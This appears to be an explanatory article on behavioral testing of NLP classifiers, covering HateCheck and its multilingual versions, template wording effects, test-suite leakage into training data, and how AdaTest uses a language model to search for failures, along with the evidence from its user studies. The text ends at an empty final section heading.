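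The overall score is also misleading. About 69% of the cases are hateful, so a program that labeled every text hateful would score about 69%, higher than the two BERT classifiers (63.2% and 60.2%), even though it couldn't distinguish hateful text from non-hateful text.

Templates allow a well-controlled comparison of a model's accuracy across groups, because the same sentences can target each group. The first BERT classifier was right on 34.9% of the templated cases about women and on 69–74% of the same cases about each of the other six groups. In ordinary test data, such a gap could come from differences in how people write about each group.

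### Test suites in other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi et al., 2022) extended the suite to ten languages, including Arabic and Spanish, with 36,582 cases. Native speakers with experience in hate speech research adapted the English cases rather than translating them literally. Some templates needed more kinds of slot because, in German for example, the words for a group change with gender, number and grammatical case.

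The researchers tested a multilingual model trained on hate speech data in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. They measured macro F1, which weights the hateful and harmless classes equally and penalizes both missed hate and false alarms. On held-out data, the model scored 84.7 in Spanish and 76.3 in Italian. On the test suite, it scored 69.5 and 69.6, so the apparent advantage in Spanish disappeared. It scored slightly higher in Mandarin (71.5), although its hate speech training data included no Mandarin. Its accuracy on negated hate was at most 43.6% in any of the ten languages, and 10.0% in Hindi.

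Writing templates by hand in every language takes a lot of work. K and colleagues automated part of it with a program that fills in an English template, machine-translates the resulting sentences, and looks for a shared structure in the translations. From the Hindi versions of "London is beautiful" and "New Delhi is beautiful", it can recover a Hindi template with a slot for the city. Each English template produced about three Hindi ones, mainly because the two languages differ in grammar.

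For sentiment tests, native speakers needed 1.8 minutes to check and correct an extracted template, 2.1 minutes to translate one, and 5.4 minutes to write one from scratch. About a third of the extracted templates needed substantial editing or removal. For instance, the translation system had translated "poor" in "the service is poor" as a Hindi word for people without money.

These errors hardly changed the target model's overall failure rate, which was 19.3% with the unchecked templates and 19.7% with the corrected ones. K and colleagues conclude that unchecked templates are good enough when nobody is available to verify them. That is probably safe for a rough estimate of the overall failure rate, but less so for a single capability. In Gujarati, the failure rate for vocabulary fell from 39.1% to 29.1% after a native speaker corrected the templates.

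*Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* presents M2C, a framework whose templates can include grammar rules. A slot can require an adjective to match the gender of a name, which gives "Julien est grand" but "Juliette est grande" in French. The researchers wrote question-answering tests in 12 languages, with 2,000 cases per template, and ran them on models up to PaLM 2, Google's strongest at the time (2023).

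PaLM 2 passed 92.8% of the tests that all 12 languages shared. On questions like "Who is not an engineer?", which BERT had always failed, it scored 100% in English and 97.2% on average. Mandarin was lowest at 76.6%. mT5-XXL, an older and smaller Google model, scored 19.1% in English.

The remaining failures were often specific to a language. Swahili speakers count the hours from sunrise and sunset, so 11:30 in the morning is 5:30. PaLM 2 answered 69% of questions about this correctly. It did worse on conditional comparisons, averaging 64.1% and scoring zero in Finnish. In one of these, someone would buy the apartment if it were a little smaller and the computer if it were a little cheaper, and the task is to choose which they would buy if it were less big.

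A score of zero from one template may reflect a quirk of that template, since the much weaker mT5-XXL got 28.7% of the same Finnish cases right. Some other failures were errors of form rather than understanding. About half of the wrong answers from PaLM 2's predecessor on Slovak negation had the wrong ending or accent.

### How much depends on the author and the wording

People with a strong interest in the method wrote CheckList's tests. *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation* (Bhatt, Jain and colleagues, 2021) tried the method on an offensive-content detector in use at Microsoft. Five people received the same written guidelines, and each independently wrote a set of templates. In an hour, a writer could produce five to seven templates covering one or two capabilities, and a full set took half a day to two days. The writers found it hard to start from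 nothing, and they could not tell which templates were good without seeing how the model responded.

The five sets had 18 to 25 templates each. The detector failed 38.0% of the cases from one set and 20.1% of those from another, and the other three sets fell in between. Since the detector and the guidelines were the same, the difference came from the people who wrote the templates. How people produce templates also matters. In the Hindi sentiment tests by K and colleagues, the target model failed 6.7% of the cases from templates written from scratch and 19.7% of those from templates that were extracted and corrected.

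*AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write the templates and save this labor. Error detection rates still ranged from 29.0% to 36.8%, depending on the test generation method.

Bhatt and colleagues asked only for offensive sentences, because missing one is worse for their product than a false alarm. As with SiftNinja, the tests therefore don't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have had a failure rate of zero. Some labels are also disputable. The guidelines list "Trump is not smart" as an example of offensive content, and many people would disagree.

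Changing a few words in a template can affect results as much as changing who wrote it. Seshadri and colleagues found that rewording sentiment templates often changed the conclusion about bias, and they found even larger swings when they tested RoBERTa as a masked language model. They measured whether it associated a personality trait more strongly with male or with female words. With the template "[person] is [trait]", it associated 21.7% of positive traits more strongly with male words. The figure rose to 66.5% when "was" replaced "is", and fell to 6.1% with "can be described as".

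A researcher who had used only "is" would have reported that RoBERTa associates good qualities mostly with women, and one who had used only "was" would have reported the opposite. Both results seem real, since the model does respond differently to the two sentences, but each template shows only how the model handles one wording. A general claim about bias needs many wordings, and the spread between their results should appear next to the average.

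This problem affects individual failures less. If a service labels "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" as negative, that is an error no matter how it handles other phrasings. Rewording templates mainly makes failure rates less reliable, along with any ranking of models that depends on small differences in those rates.

### What newer models still get wrong

Researchers can use HateCheck to compare older classifiers with language models that get instructions instead of special training. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports results for three such models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. The table compares their error rates, in percent, with those from the original study.

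| Harmless text that the model flagged | BERT, two versions | Perspective | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate | 87.2 and 88.0 | 96.2 | 37.0 | under 24 | 22.0 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 73.4 and 67.1 | 84.4 | 93.8 | 76.6 | 84.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate directly | 70.9 and 70.2 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 42.1 | 68.9 |

The models had improved a lot on negated hate but not on quoted hate. Llama-3 was wrong on only 8% of neutral statements about protected groups, so it was not simply flagging every mention of them. Most of its errors were on harmless sentences that contained hateful words. Mistral more often failed to flag hate, and it missed 42% of the cases that expressed contempt indirectly.

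Stronger models show the same pattern in milder form. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with 13,579 cases validated by native speakers. It tested 12 models on these cases and on an earlier suite for four language varieties spoken in Singapore. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did best in all eight language varieties, with F1 scores from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian. Google's Gemini scored between 74.8 and 84.6, and DeepSeek between 66.0 and 77.3.

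Most of the models caught direct threats, slurs and hateful profanity. They scored lowest on both kinds of counter-speech and were still weak on negated hate. Leading companies have released much stronger models since o3, so these figures are better evidence of which errors persist longest than of how often the best models of late 2026 make them.

*Test It Before You Trust It* applied changes like CheckList's to 50 chat messages for sentiment analysis and 50 yes/no questions for another task, and found errors in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With only 50 items per task, one error moves a rate by two percentage points. Some of the expectations also look doubtful. In the paper's example of a negation that should reverse the answer, "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" becomes "would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?". The right answer to both questions is "no", so a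 model that answered correctly would fail the test.

### Public suites as training data

Anyone can download the CheckList and HateCheck tests with their labels, and developers train large language models on web text. A newer model may therefore pass a test because the answers were in its training data.

Bhatt and colleagues ran an experiment to repair their detector that also indicates how training on a test suite would affect the results. They retrained the detector five times, each time adding about 50,000 cases from one author's templates. On unseen cases from the same templates, the failure rate fell to 4.0% in one run and to practically zero in the other four. On the other authors' sets, it fell only from 29.4% to 21.2% on average. The detector learned something general, but most of the improvement was confined to the templates it had trained on. If a public suite leaks into training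 data, a model may score almost perfectly on it and still fail about a fifth of cases that test the same capabilities in different words.

Leaked test answers can't explain all of the newer results. Llama-3 could have seen HateCheck in training, yet it misjudged nearly all of the counter-speech that quoted hate speech. PaLM 2 passed negation tests in 12 languages that were built from templates new at the time, although similar English questions had been public for three years.

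A tester who suspects that a suite's published sentences leaked into a model's training data can write new templates for the same behavior and compare the failure rates. Since rewording changes the rates even without a leak, the tester should also run both versions on a model trained before the suite came out. If the recent model fails much more often on the new wording but the older model does not, the recent model has probably learned the published sentences.

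## How AdaTest searches for failures with a language model

AdaTest addresses two difficulties that template writers had: starting from nothing, and judging a test before seeing how the model responds. A language model, called the proposer model, writes new test cases similar to the user's existing ones. AdaTest immediately runs the target model on each one and shows the user the most likely failures first. Ribeiro and Lundberg used OpenAI's GPT-3 as the proposer model, and their tool also supports open models.

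### One round of the testing loop

The user opens a topic, which is a folder of test cases about one kind of behavior. For the case "I am a black woman", the expectation might be that a sentiment classifier does not label the sentence negative. A round then goes like this:

1. AdaTest picks several cases from the topic, seven by default, and lists them in a prompt.
2. The proposer model continues the list, typically with 25 to 150 new cases.
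3. The target model processes every new case, and AdaTest computes a failure score for each.
4. AdaTest sorts the cases, with the highest failure scores first.
5. The user reads the top few, keeps the valid ones, and files them in the topic or in a subtopic.
6. AdaTest draws on the kept cases for the next prompt.

The failure score measures how strongly a case fails. If the expectation is "not negative", the score can be the probability of "negative", and the case fails when "negative" is the most probable label. Other expectations concern the text a model produces. A Portuguese translation of "The cake's icing" should not contain *cereja*, the word for cherry, and a text generator's continuation of "Immigrants are" should not be labeled toxic by a separate classifier. For such tests, the score may be only a pass or a fail.

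In their main example, Ribeiro and Lundberg started a topic called Sensitive with CheckList cases that Microsoft's sentiment service had labeled correctly. The first round of suggestions included "I am a racial minority", which the service labeled negative. The user sorted the valid suggestions into two subtopics, Racial and Immigration. Immigration had only borderline failures, so the user opened it and asked for more suggestions. The next batch contained a stronger failure, "I am an undocumented new hire". It also contained "I can't keep living in fear", which the user did not keep, presumably because it really is negative. Within a few rounds, the user also had confident failures on other subjects, such as "I am a cancer survivor" and "I am hard of hearing".

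### The test tree

Topics and subtopics form a test tree, which the user browses like folders on a computer. A user may start from CheckList's capabilities, but the tree then grows wherever the target model turns out to have problems.

A case's place in the tree also affects what the proposer model writes next, because AdaTest builds each prompt mainly from cases directly in the open topic. It mostly leaves cases in subtopics out of the parent topic's prompts so that a well-explored subtopic doesn't dominate the suggestions. A user who wants more cases like those in a subtopic can open it.

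When a new topic has no cases, AdaTest borrows some from nearby topics, writes each case's topic above it, and ends the prompt with the name of the empty topic. The proposer model uses that name and the borrowed cases to generate cases for the new topic. It can suggest names for new topics in the same way, so a user with a small starting tree can sometimes fill a whole branch without writing a sentence.

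A saved tree can be run on another model, just as a CheckList test suite can. Most topics in the Sensitive tree immediately revealed failures in Google's sentiment service. The immigration topic did not, but one round of suggestions produced "I am an immigrant myself", which the service labeled negative. The enlarged topic revealed no failures in Amazon's service until another round added cases such as "I am a DREAMer". Passing a tree is therefore weak evidence that a model is reliable if the user built the tree against a different model.

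### How AdaTest builds a prompt

The prompt contains only a list of quoted sentences. Ribeiro and Lundberg tried other formats, including some that began with instructions, and found that prompts with less notation worked better. They leave out the expected output when it is the same for every case in the prompt. They also ask for one new item at a time, because items in a long generated list tend to converge on one subject. Seven examples were enough to steer GPT-3 without making every suggestion copy the same pattern.

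The choice of those seven cases determines where the search goes. AdaTest gives each available case a weight, puts the case with the highest weight in the prompt, recalculates the weights, and repeats until the prompt is full. The weight is a product of several factors:

- **Failure score.** Cases that the target model fails, or nearly fails, get more weight.
- **Topic membership.** Cases outside the open topic, or inside one of its subtopics, get a very strong penalty.
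- **Noise.** AdaTest adds one standard deviation of random Gaussian noise to the scores, so that cases with similar scores have similar chances.
- **Skipping.** Each case has a 25% chance of a penalty that amounts to skipping it. Otherwise one strong failure, found early, would top every prompt.
- **Diversity.** A case loses weight if it resembles one already in the prompt. To measure this, AdaTest turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and computes the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

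The paper's appendix describes the penalties in words and does not give their sizes. One way to write the product is

$$w_i = (s_i + \varepsilon_i)\; t_i\; k_i\; \Big(1 - \max_{j \in S} \cos(e_i, e_j)\Big),$$

where $s_i$ is the failure score of case $i$, $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise, $t_i$ is the topic factor, $k_i$ is the skipping factor, $e_i$ is the embedding, and $S$ is the set of cases already chosen. For the first choice $S$ is empty, and the last factor is 1.

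Suppose a topic holds five invented test cases, all negative remarks about restaurants that a classifier should not label positive. The failure score is the probability the classifier gives to "positive", and the prompt has room for two cases. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.19, which sets the size of the noise. Case A happens to be skipped and case E is in a subtopic called Sarcasm, so AdaTest multiplies both their weights by 0.01.

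| Case | Failure score | With noise | Weight, first choice | Similarity to C | Weight, second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "I didn't think the soup was good." (skipped) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.009 | 0.95 | 0.000 |
| B. "I didn't think the stew was good." | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.95 | 0.025 |
| C. "I didn't think the fish was good." | 0.55 | 0.67 | **0.670** | – | – |
| D. "We wanted to love this place, but no." | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.440 | 0.50 | **0.220** |
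| E. "Great, another hair in my salad." (subtopic) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.009 | 0.40 | 0.005 |

C ranks first because the noise raised it above B. B would have ranked second on its score alone, but it is almost the same sentence as C, so it keeps only a twentieth of its weight and D ranks second instead.

AdaTest then reverses the list, so the prompt lists D and then C, and the proposer model writes the next line. Ribeiro and Lundberg put the strongest case last because language models give more weight to text near the end of a prompt.

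AdaTest repeats the whole selection several times per round, with new random draws, to produce several different prompts. If the user asks for 100 suggestions and there are ten prompts, the language model completes each prompt ten times. Using more prompts makes the suggestions more varied but takes more computation, since completions of the same prompt share some of the computation. AdaTest creates as many prompts as it can without increasing the computation by more than half.

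### A climb from 0 to 0.94

One participant in the user study of AdaTest was testing how Microsoft's sentiment service handled negated praise. Over successive rounds, this person added four suggestions to the topic:

| Suggested case | Probability of "positive" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "This is not good" | 0 | passes |
| "I didn't think the pizza was any good" | 0.28 | passes |
| "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" | 0.60 | fails |
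| "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | 0.94 | fails |

The service has three labels, so the most probable one always has a probability of at least a third. The second case is below that at 0.28, so it still passes. The fourth case fails with high confidence.

Ribeiro and Lundberg call this hill climbing, after a family of search methods that repeatedly move from the current point to a better one nearby. Nobody had to know in advance which changes would raise the score. The proposer model wrote variations without access to the service's probabilities, sorting moved the higher-scoring ones to the top, and the user confirmed that the remarks really were negative. A person might have guessed that "I didn't think" would cause more trouble than "not", since it puts more words between the negation and "good", but it is much harder to guess that the sentence about eggs would score 0.34 higher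 than the one about escargot.

The climb also depended on a continuous score. If each test had been marked only as pass or fail, the pizza sentence would have looked no more promising than "This is not good", and the user might well have skipped it.

Microsoft gives a similar example in its account of AdaTest. The search started from statements that a commercial model handled correctly, such as "I have never been happier", and quickly reached "I don't think that I've ever seen a nicer town", which the model mislabeled as negative. Both are examples that the developers selected, so they don't indicate how often a search finds such failures.

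*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) applies a version of the loop to images, retrieving pictures from a collection of five billion instead of generating text. In a controlled comparison on 12 broad topics, such as photos of bananas, the researchers compared a search that used only the topic's name with an adaptive search that also moved toward pictures similar to earlier failures. They labeled the first 100 pictures from each. The adaptive search found significantly more failures, and its advantage appeared once it had a few failures to work from. In a separate study with 40 people, users found nearly twice as many failures with the adaptive tool. That tool also had topic suggestions and automatic labels, however, so the second result is weaker evidence for the adaptive search itself.

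### The comparison with Markov chain Monte Carlo

Ribeiro and Lundberg describe the loop as "similar in spirit" to Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is hard to sample directly. The method moves from point to point. At a point $u$, it proposes a new point $v$ and either moves there or stays put. *A pedestrian's approach to Bayesian methods for inverse problems* (2026) gives a standard rule for accepting the proposal, with probability

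$$a(u,v) = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(v)}{\pi(u)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the distribution of interest. The method always moves to a more probable point, and it moves to one that is half as probable half of the time. This simple rule requires symmetric proposals, meaning that $v$ is as likely to be proposed from $u$ as $u$ is from $v$. In the long run, under fairly general conditions, the share of steps spent at each point matches $\pi$.

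In the MCMC analogy, the proposer model makes the proposals and the user accepts or rejects them. People can play this role in actual MCMC. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) describes a procedure in which a participant repeatedly chooses between the current item and a new one, and *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) adapts it to GPT-4. But with symmetric proposals, the chooser must accept the new item $x'$ over the current item $x$ with probability $p(x')/(p(x') + p(x))$. For example, a new item three times as probable as the current one should be accepted 75% of the time.

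AdaTest users, by contrast, can keep any number of cases from a batch that AdaTest has already sorted by failure score, and they have no reason to accept a weaker case some fixed share of the time. The next prompt can draw on everything in the topic, so there is no single current point. The proposals also aren't symmetric. GPT-3 might readily write a sentence about eggs after one about escargot, but rarely write one about escargot after one about eggs.

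A simpler version of the loop comes closer. Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, consider a user who accepts every suggestion that belongs to a concept, such as "neutral sentences about religion", and rejects the rest. Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs in the concept, and let $T(x' \mid x)$ be the probability of moving from $x$ to $x'$, counting rejected suggestions as staying put. If the search can get from any case to any other, its long-run distribution is $P$ provided that

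$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[T(x' \mid x)\big] = P(x').$$

In words, if the cases already occur with the right frequencies, another step must leave those frequencies unchanged. This condition is demanding, and a language model is not guaranteed to meet it. But to find failures, Khani and Ribeiro need only the weaker condition that some chain of suggestions connects any two cases in the concept. A search that meets this weaker condition will eventually reach every failure, but it may take far longer than a person is willing to spend.

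AdaTest deliberately collects failures, so the share of failures among its saved cases can't be used to estimate how often the target model fails on a topic. A true MCMC sample would allow that estimate.

### Why many suggestions can be wrong

Many of GPT-3's test cases were invalid, but the user checks each one before keeping it, so only a reasonable share of the *top-ranked* suggestions had to be valid.

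Suppose that only 50 of 100 suggestions are valid, and that the target model fails on 8 of those. Of the 50 invalid suggestions, 10 also get high failure scores. The other 40 are garbled or off-topic sentences with low scores, and the user never looks at them. The user finds all 8 real failures by reading the top 18 suggestions instead of all 100.

In general, let $v$ be the share of suggestions that are valid, $f$ the target model's failure rate on the valid ones, and $g$ the share of invalid ones that also get high scores. The share of real failures among the high scorers is

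$$\frac{v f}{v f + (1-v)\,g}.$$

In the example this is $0.08/(0.08 + 0.10)$, or 44%. Suppose the developers improve the target model until it fails on only 2% of valid cases, while the proposer model stays the same. The high scorers then include one real failure and the same 10 invalid cases, so the share drops to 9%. So a proposer model that is good enough for testing a weak classifier can produce mostly false alarms for a strong one. A user can compensate for a while by asking for more suggestions, but that also means reading more invalid ones.

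### Where the search goes wrong

The false alarms come from the ranking. A high failure score means that the target model's output conflicts with the expectation, and either could be wrong. Each suggestion inherits its topic's expectation, such as "not negative". If the proposer model writes a negative sentence for that topic, a good classifier will label it negative with high confidence, and the sentence will go to the top of the list. In an AdaTest screenshot from the paper, the suggestion just below a valid failure has a high score because it is a positive sentence in a topic for negative statements.

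If a tired or hurried user keeps such a case, it adds one false failure and tends to lead to more. Its high score makes it a strong candidate for the next prompt, probably near the end, where it has the most influence. The proposer model will then tend to write similar sentences, and the target model's correct answers to those will again look like failures.

Suggestions also get worse as topics get broader. At the top of the tree, AdaTest looks for cases that belong to none of the existing topics, and Ribeiro and Lundberg acknowledge that few of the results may be usable. The proposer model has little to imitate when its prompt contains seven sentences about different things. The two recommend asking for new topic names instead, which tends to work better at that level. The user can ignore bad names, even if there are many.

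The loop is weakest at finding failures unlike the ones it has already saved. The random noise, the skipping and the diversity penalty all vary which of a topic's cases go into the prompt, but they can only choose from saved cases. For example, if every saved case about negation is a restaurant review, every example in the prompt will be a restaurant review too.

Khani and Ribeiro showed that many failures can remain after AdaTest's search has stopped finding new ones easily. They took a duplicate-question detector that Ribeiro and Lundberg had repaired with AdaTest until new failures became hard to find. Starting from the same saved cases, they used CoDev, which trains a separate small model on one concept and looks for inputs on which it and the repaired model disagree. CoDev quickly revealed about five more kinds of bug per concept. For example, the repaired model treated "How can I become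 a mysterious person?" and "How can I become someone with no mystery?" as duplicates. This was not an equal comparison of the two tools, because CoDev had AdaTest's cases to build on.

Users contribute to the narrowness too. In *Beyond Testers' Biases*, Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) observed that people using a reimplementation of AdaTest increasingly returned to groups of concepts they had already covered. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) point out that users can't see what the proposer model treats as similar, which makes the model hard to steer.

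### Repairing the model and testing again

The testing loop is part of a larger debugging loop. Once users have collected enough failures, they fine-tune the target model by training it a little further on those cases, mixed with some of its original training data. Then they run the testing loop again on the new model. This second search is essential because fine-tuning often overcorrects. After fine-tuning on neutral statements about immigration, one RoBERTa classifier passed all of those cases but labeled almost every statement about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". Another round of testing exposed this shortcut, and further fine-tuning removed it. Cases used for fine-tuning can no longer serve as tests, but AdaTest makes it easy to produce new ones. Microsoft warns that another shortcut may remain after the last round.

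## What the AdaTest experiments show

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with other tools in two user studies, one with NLP experts and one with people who had no technical training. They also collected case studies from commercial systems and measured how well AdaTest's test cases could repair a model. Most of the evidence for AdaTest comes from this one paper by the tool's developers.

### Experts with AdaTest and with CheckList

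The expert study had ten participants from industry and academia, all with a background in machine learning and NLP. They tested Microsoft's sentiment service and GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model used here for auto-complete. Each participant did eight tasks of eight minutes, each on one model and one topic. They tested each of four topics once with AdaTest and once with CheckList. Every task started with four cases that the model passed, and the participant tried to find as many failures on that topic as possible.

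Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as without it, and the advantage held on every topic. Among 80 combinations of user and task, Ribeiro and Lundberg report only one in which a user found fewer failures with AdaTest, by a single test. Since each comparison uses two tasks, this is probably one exception in 40 comparisons.

Ten people is a small sample but enough to establish which tool was faster. If the tools were equally good, the chance that all ten would do better with AdaTest is 1 in 1,024. The size of the advantage is less certain because it depends on how the study was set up.

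Several choices made the comparison fairer. The researchers built a web interface for CheckList that matched AdaTest's and showed the model's output immediately. They randomized which tool came first, which matters because people knew more about a topic the second time they tested it. They also removed invalid cases and near-duplicates before counting. Ribeiro was lead author on both papers, so he had little reason to make CheckList look bad.

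Other choices favored AdaTest. In the earlier user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, most of CheckList's benefit came from its list of capabilities, which told people what to test. Here the researchers supplied the topics, so the list helped little. They also removed near-duplicates, which is reasonable but counts against templates, because templates are designed to produce many similar cases. Eight minutes is also a short time to write templates, whose main advantage is that a developer can reuse them. The fivefold gain therefore applies to finding distinct failures quickly in a topic that someone else has chosen.

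The paper's introduction describes the result as "bugs" per minute, but the study counted failures, which are individual test cases. Ten failures on negated praise may all expose the same weakness. The count also does not account for severity, since a positive sentence labeled neutral counts as much as one labeled negative.

### Failures in topics that had looked safe

CheckList had already tested the same sentiment service on similar topics. The service failed 4% of a test that included clearly positive sentences, and 0% of a test of negated praise. Yet participants in the new study found many failures in both topics. Some depended on small differences in wording:

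| Sentence | Label from the service | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "I really liked this place" | positive | yes |
| "I really like this place" | neutral | no |
| "I will not be coming back" | negative | yes |
| The same sentence, with a clause added about being sure to find a better place | positive | no |

Ribeiro and Lundberg observed that people explored a much wider variety of behaviors with AdaTest, even compared with CheckList's templates. A template writer would have little reason to vary the tense of "like", since nobody would expect it to matter here. A language model that writes a hundred variations will probably include both tenses.

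The new failures are consistent with the 4% figure, because a search can find many failures even in a topic that the model usually handles well. If the service fails on 4% of valid suggestions, a batch of 100 contains about four failures, and AdaTest sorts them toward the top. A participant who got through one batch a minute could collect about 32 failures in eight minutes, even if the search never improved.

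The 0% figure is harder to reconcile with the new results. If the test's 500 cases had been independent, passing all of them would suggest a true failure rate below about 0.6%. But that bound applies only to the kinds of sentences the templates produce. Participants found that the service labeled "I didn't think the food was that good" and "I couldn't wait to leave" as positive. The second sentence doesn't fit negated praise well, because "couldn't wait" is an idiom for eagerness, so participants may have interpreted the topic more broadly than the template writers did.

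The service may also have changed between the two studies. Ribeiro and colleagues ran the CheckList tests in 2019 and 2020, and the AdaTest paper appeared in May 2022. Rerunning the old CheckList suite during the new study would have separated the effect of the tool from the effect of any change in the service.

### People without technical training

The other user study had 24 participants in the United States, half of whom described themselves as progressive and half as conservative. They varied in age and occupation, and none had a background in programming, data science or machine learning. They tested Perspective, the toxicity classifier that had flagged nearly every sentence of negated hate in HateCheck.

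Participants had to find acceptable political statements that Perspective labeled toxic, with left-wing opinions as one topic and right-wing opinions as the other. They were to write only statements they would feel comfortable posting online. For the topic that did not match their own views, they role-played someone on the other side.

The baseline was an improved version of Dynabench, a platform on which people write inputs meant to fool a model. The interface updated Perspective's prediction at every keystroke, so people could see immediately whether changing a word affected the prediction. For each topic, participants used this interface for five minutes and then AdaTest for ten.

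Non-experts found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as without it. Microsoft describes the improvement as "up to" tenfold, which is a slightly weaker claim. Without AdaTest, the non-experts had to type each test case, while the experts could generate cases from templates, so the figure does not mean that non-experts benefited twice as much as experts.

AdaTest always came second, so people could apply what they had already learned about Perspective. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated the effect of learning from the baseline sessions, in which participants did up to 2.5 times as well on their second topic as on their first. If learning accounted for a factor of 2.5, AdaTest would still be responsible for a fourfold gain:

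$$\frac{10}{2.5} = 4.$$

The true effect of learning was probably smaller. People had practiced for 15 minutes, including ten with AdaTest, before their second baseline session, but for only five minutes before they first used AdaTest.

The estimate doesn't account for the different session lengths. AdaTest builds on failures it has already found, so its rate may rise after a slow start, and people who type tests by hand may also get faster after the first five minutes. But both rates may fall once people have found the easy failures. Equal session lengths and a random order of tools would have avoided both problems.

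### Testers who speak for another group

Whether a political statement is acceptable depends on who is judging it, so Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited six more people, each of whom reviewed the failures written for their own political side. These raters decided whether they could see themselves appropriately posting each statement.

They approved statements by testers from their own side about twice as often as statements by testers who were pretending to be on that side. If that ratio held for every tester, a tester who found 20 failures while pretending would end up with about as many approved failures as one who found 10 for their own side.

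The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only six raters, and people with the same politics disagree about what is acceptable to post. But a difference in this direction is easy to believe. A progressive who imitates a conservative may write a caricature, and Perspective may be right to flag it. AdaTest can't correct this, because the tester decides which suggestions to keep. It can even produce more caricatures, because the proposer model generates tests similar to the ones the tester keeps.

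Ribeiro and Lundberg conclude that it may be important to recruit testers from the groups that a model's errors could affect. It is hard to find experts in every such group, so a tool that people can use without training has a practical advantage that the failure counts don't measure.

### Case studies with commercial systems

In one case study, a bilingual speaker with no technical background tested two products from a large software company: a translation system and a named entity recognition system, which finds names in a text and labels them by type. In the translation system, the tester looked for English sentences whose Portuguese translations had the wrong or inconsistent grammatical gender, such as the masculine word for "doctor" in a sentence about someone's wife. In the named entity recognition system, the tester looked for errors with the label "person".

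The tester spent 20 minutes on each system, divided between AdaTest and an interface like Dynabench. In translation, the tester found 32 failures with AdaTest and 4 without it. In name recognition, the counts were 16 and 0.

The failures found with AdaTest were also more varied. When writing by hand, the tester combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about family members and professions, such as "My mom is a doctor". The 32 translation failures found with AdaTest had 30 different subjects and 27 predicates, including "The woman with the red dress is my best friend".

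In name recognition, the system labeled organizations, products and animals as people. One sentence it failed on was "Nathan the dog likes to spend time at the farm". Whether this is an error depends on how the label is defined, because Nathan is a personal name even when it belongs to a dog. Only one person did these tests, so we can't tell from the results how much the gain varies between testers.

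Test trees also helped across tasks. Ribeiro and Lundberg took topics from a tree for sentiment analysis and adapted them to commercial translation services. They translated sentences from English into another language and back, and native speakers marked the errors. "I am a legal immigrant" came back from Portuguese as "i am a cool immigrant", because *legal* also means "cool" in Brazilian slang. "I don't recommend this dish" came back as "I highly recommend this dish". The researchers chose these examples to show that the search transfers to a new task, so the examples are weak evidence of how often translation fails.

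In another case, a team maintained a system for matching text to videos that had already been through several external reviews by people trying to make it misbehave. In one short session with AdaTest, the team found new problems, including gender bias, and used them in its repair process. The team did not run a comparable session with another tool, so the case mainly shows that the earlier reviews had missed some problems.

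### The task-detection team

The most informative case study tested whether AdaTest's cases improved a model on real-world text. A team of machine learning scientists was building a classifier to decide whether a sentence in an email or meeting note describes a task, as "I will run the experiment tomorrow" does. According to Microsoft, the team had worked on the classifier for three months. The team had already used CheckList to find failures and GPT-3 to write training examples that would fix them.

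After a five-minute demonstration, two team members searched for failures with AdaTest for an hour. They found problems they had never thought to test for, such as the model's error on "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck". They also found problems they thought they had fixed. For example, the model wrongly labeled sentences about waiting, like "John will wait for the decision", as tasks. Their earlier CheckList tests had replaced names with other names but never with pronouns. Using AdaTest, they found that the model's answer could change between "Karen will implement the feature" and "I will implement the feature".

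One member then spent about three hours repairing the model and testing it again. After the model was trained to label "the experiment will be run next week" as a task, it began to label "the event will be attended by the dean" as one too. The next round of testing exposed this error, and further training fixed it.

To measure the result, Ribeiro and Lundberg collected and labeled two new data sets from sources that the team had not used for training. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of sentences flagged as tasks that really are tasks) and recall (the share of real tasks that the model flags):

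$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The scores below are out of 100. Random guessing scored only 10.0 and 18.1 because the classes are unbalanced.

| Model | Data set 1 | Data set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| With the team's earlier GPT-3 examples | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| With AdaTest cases | 77.3 | 76.5 |

The average gain over the GPT-3 examples is 11.1 points. Better text generation can't explain it, because the team had used the same language model before. The gain more likely came from the repeated testing after each repair, and the team came to suspect that its earlier examples had taught the model shortcuts.

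The team also knew its model's weaknesses much better by the time it tried AdaTest, and nobody spent the same extra hours on the old method. Even so, the repaired model did better on both new data sets, which contained text from actual sources. The user studies don't show whether AdaTest helps with such text, because a high failure count could consist of odd sentences that no one writes.

### Repairing a model with the test cases

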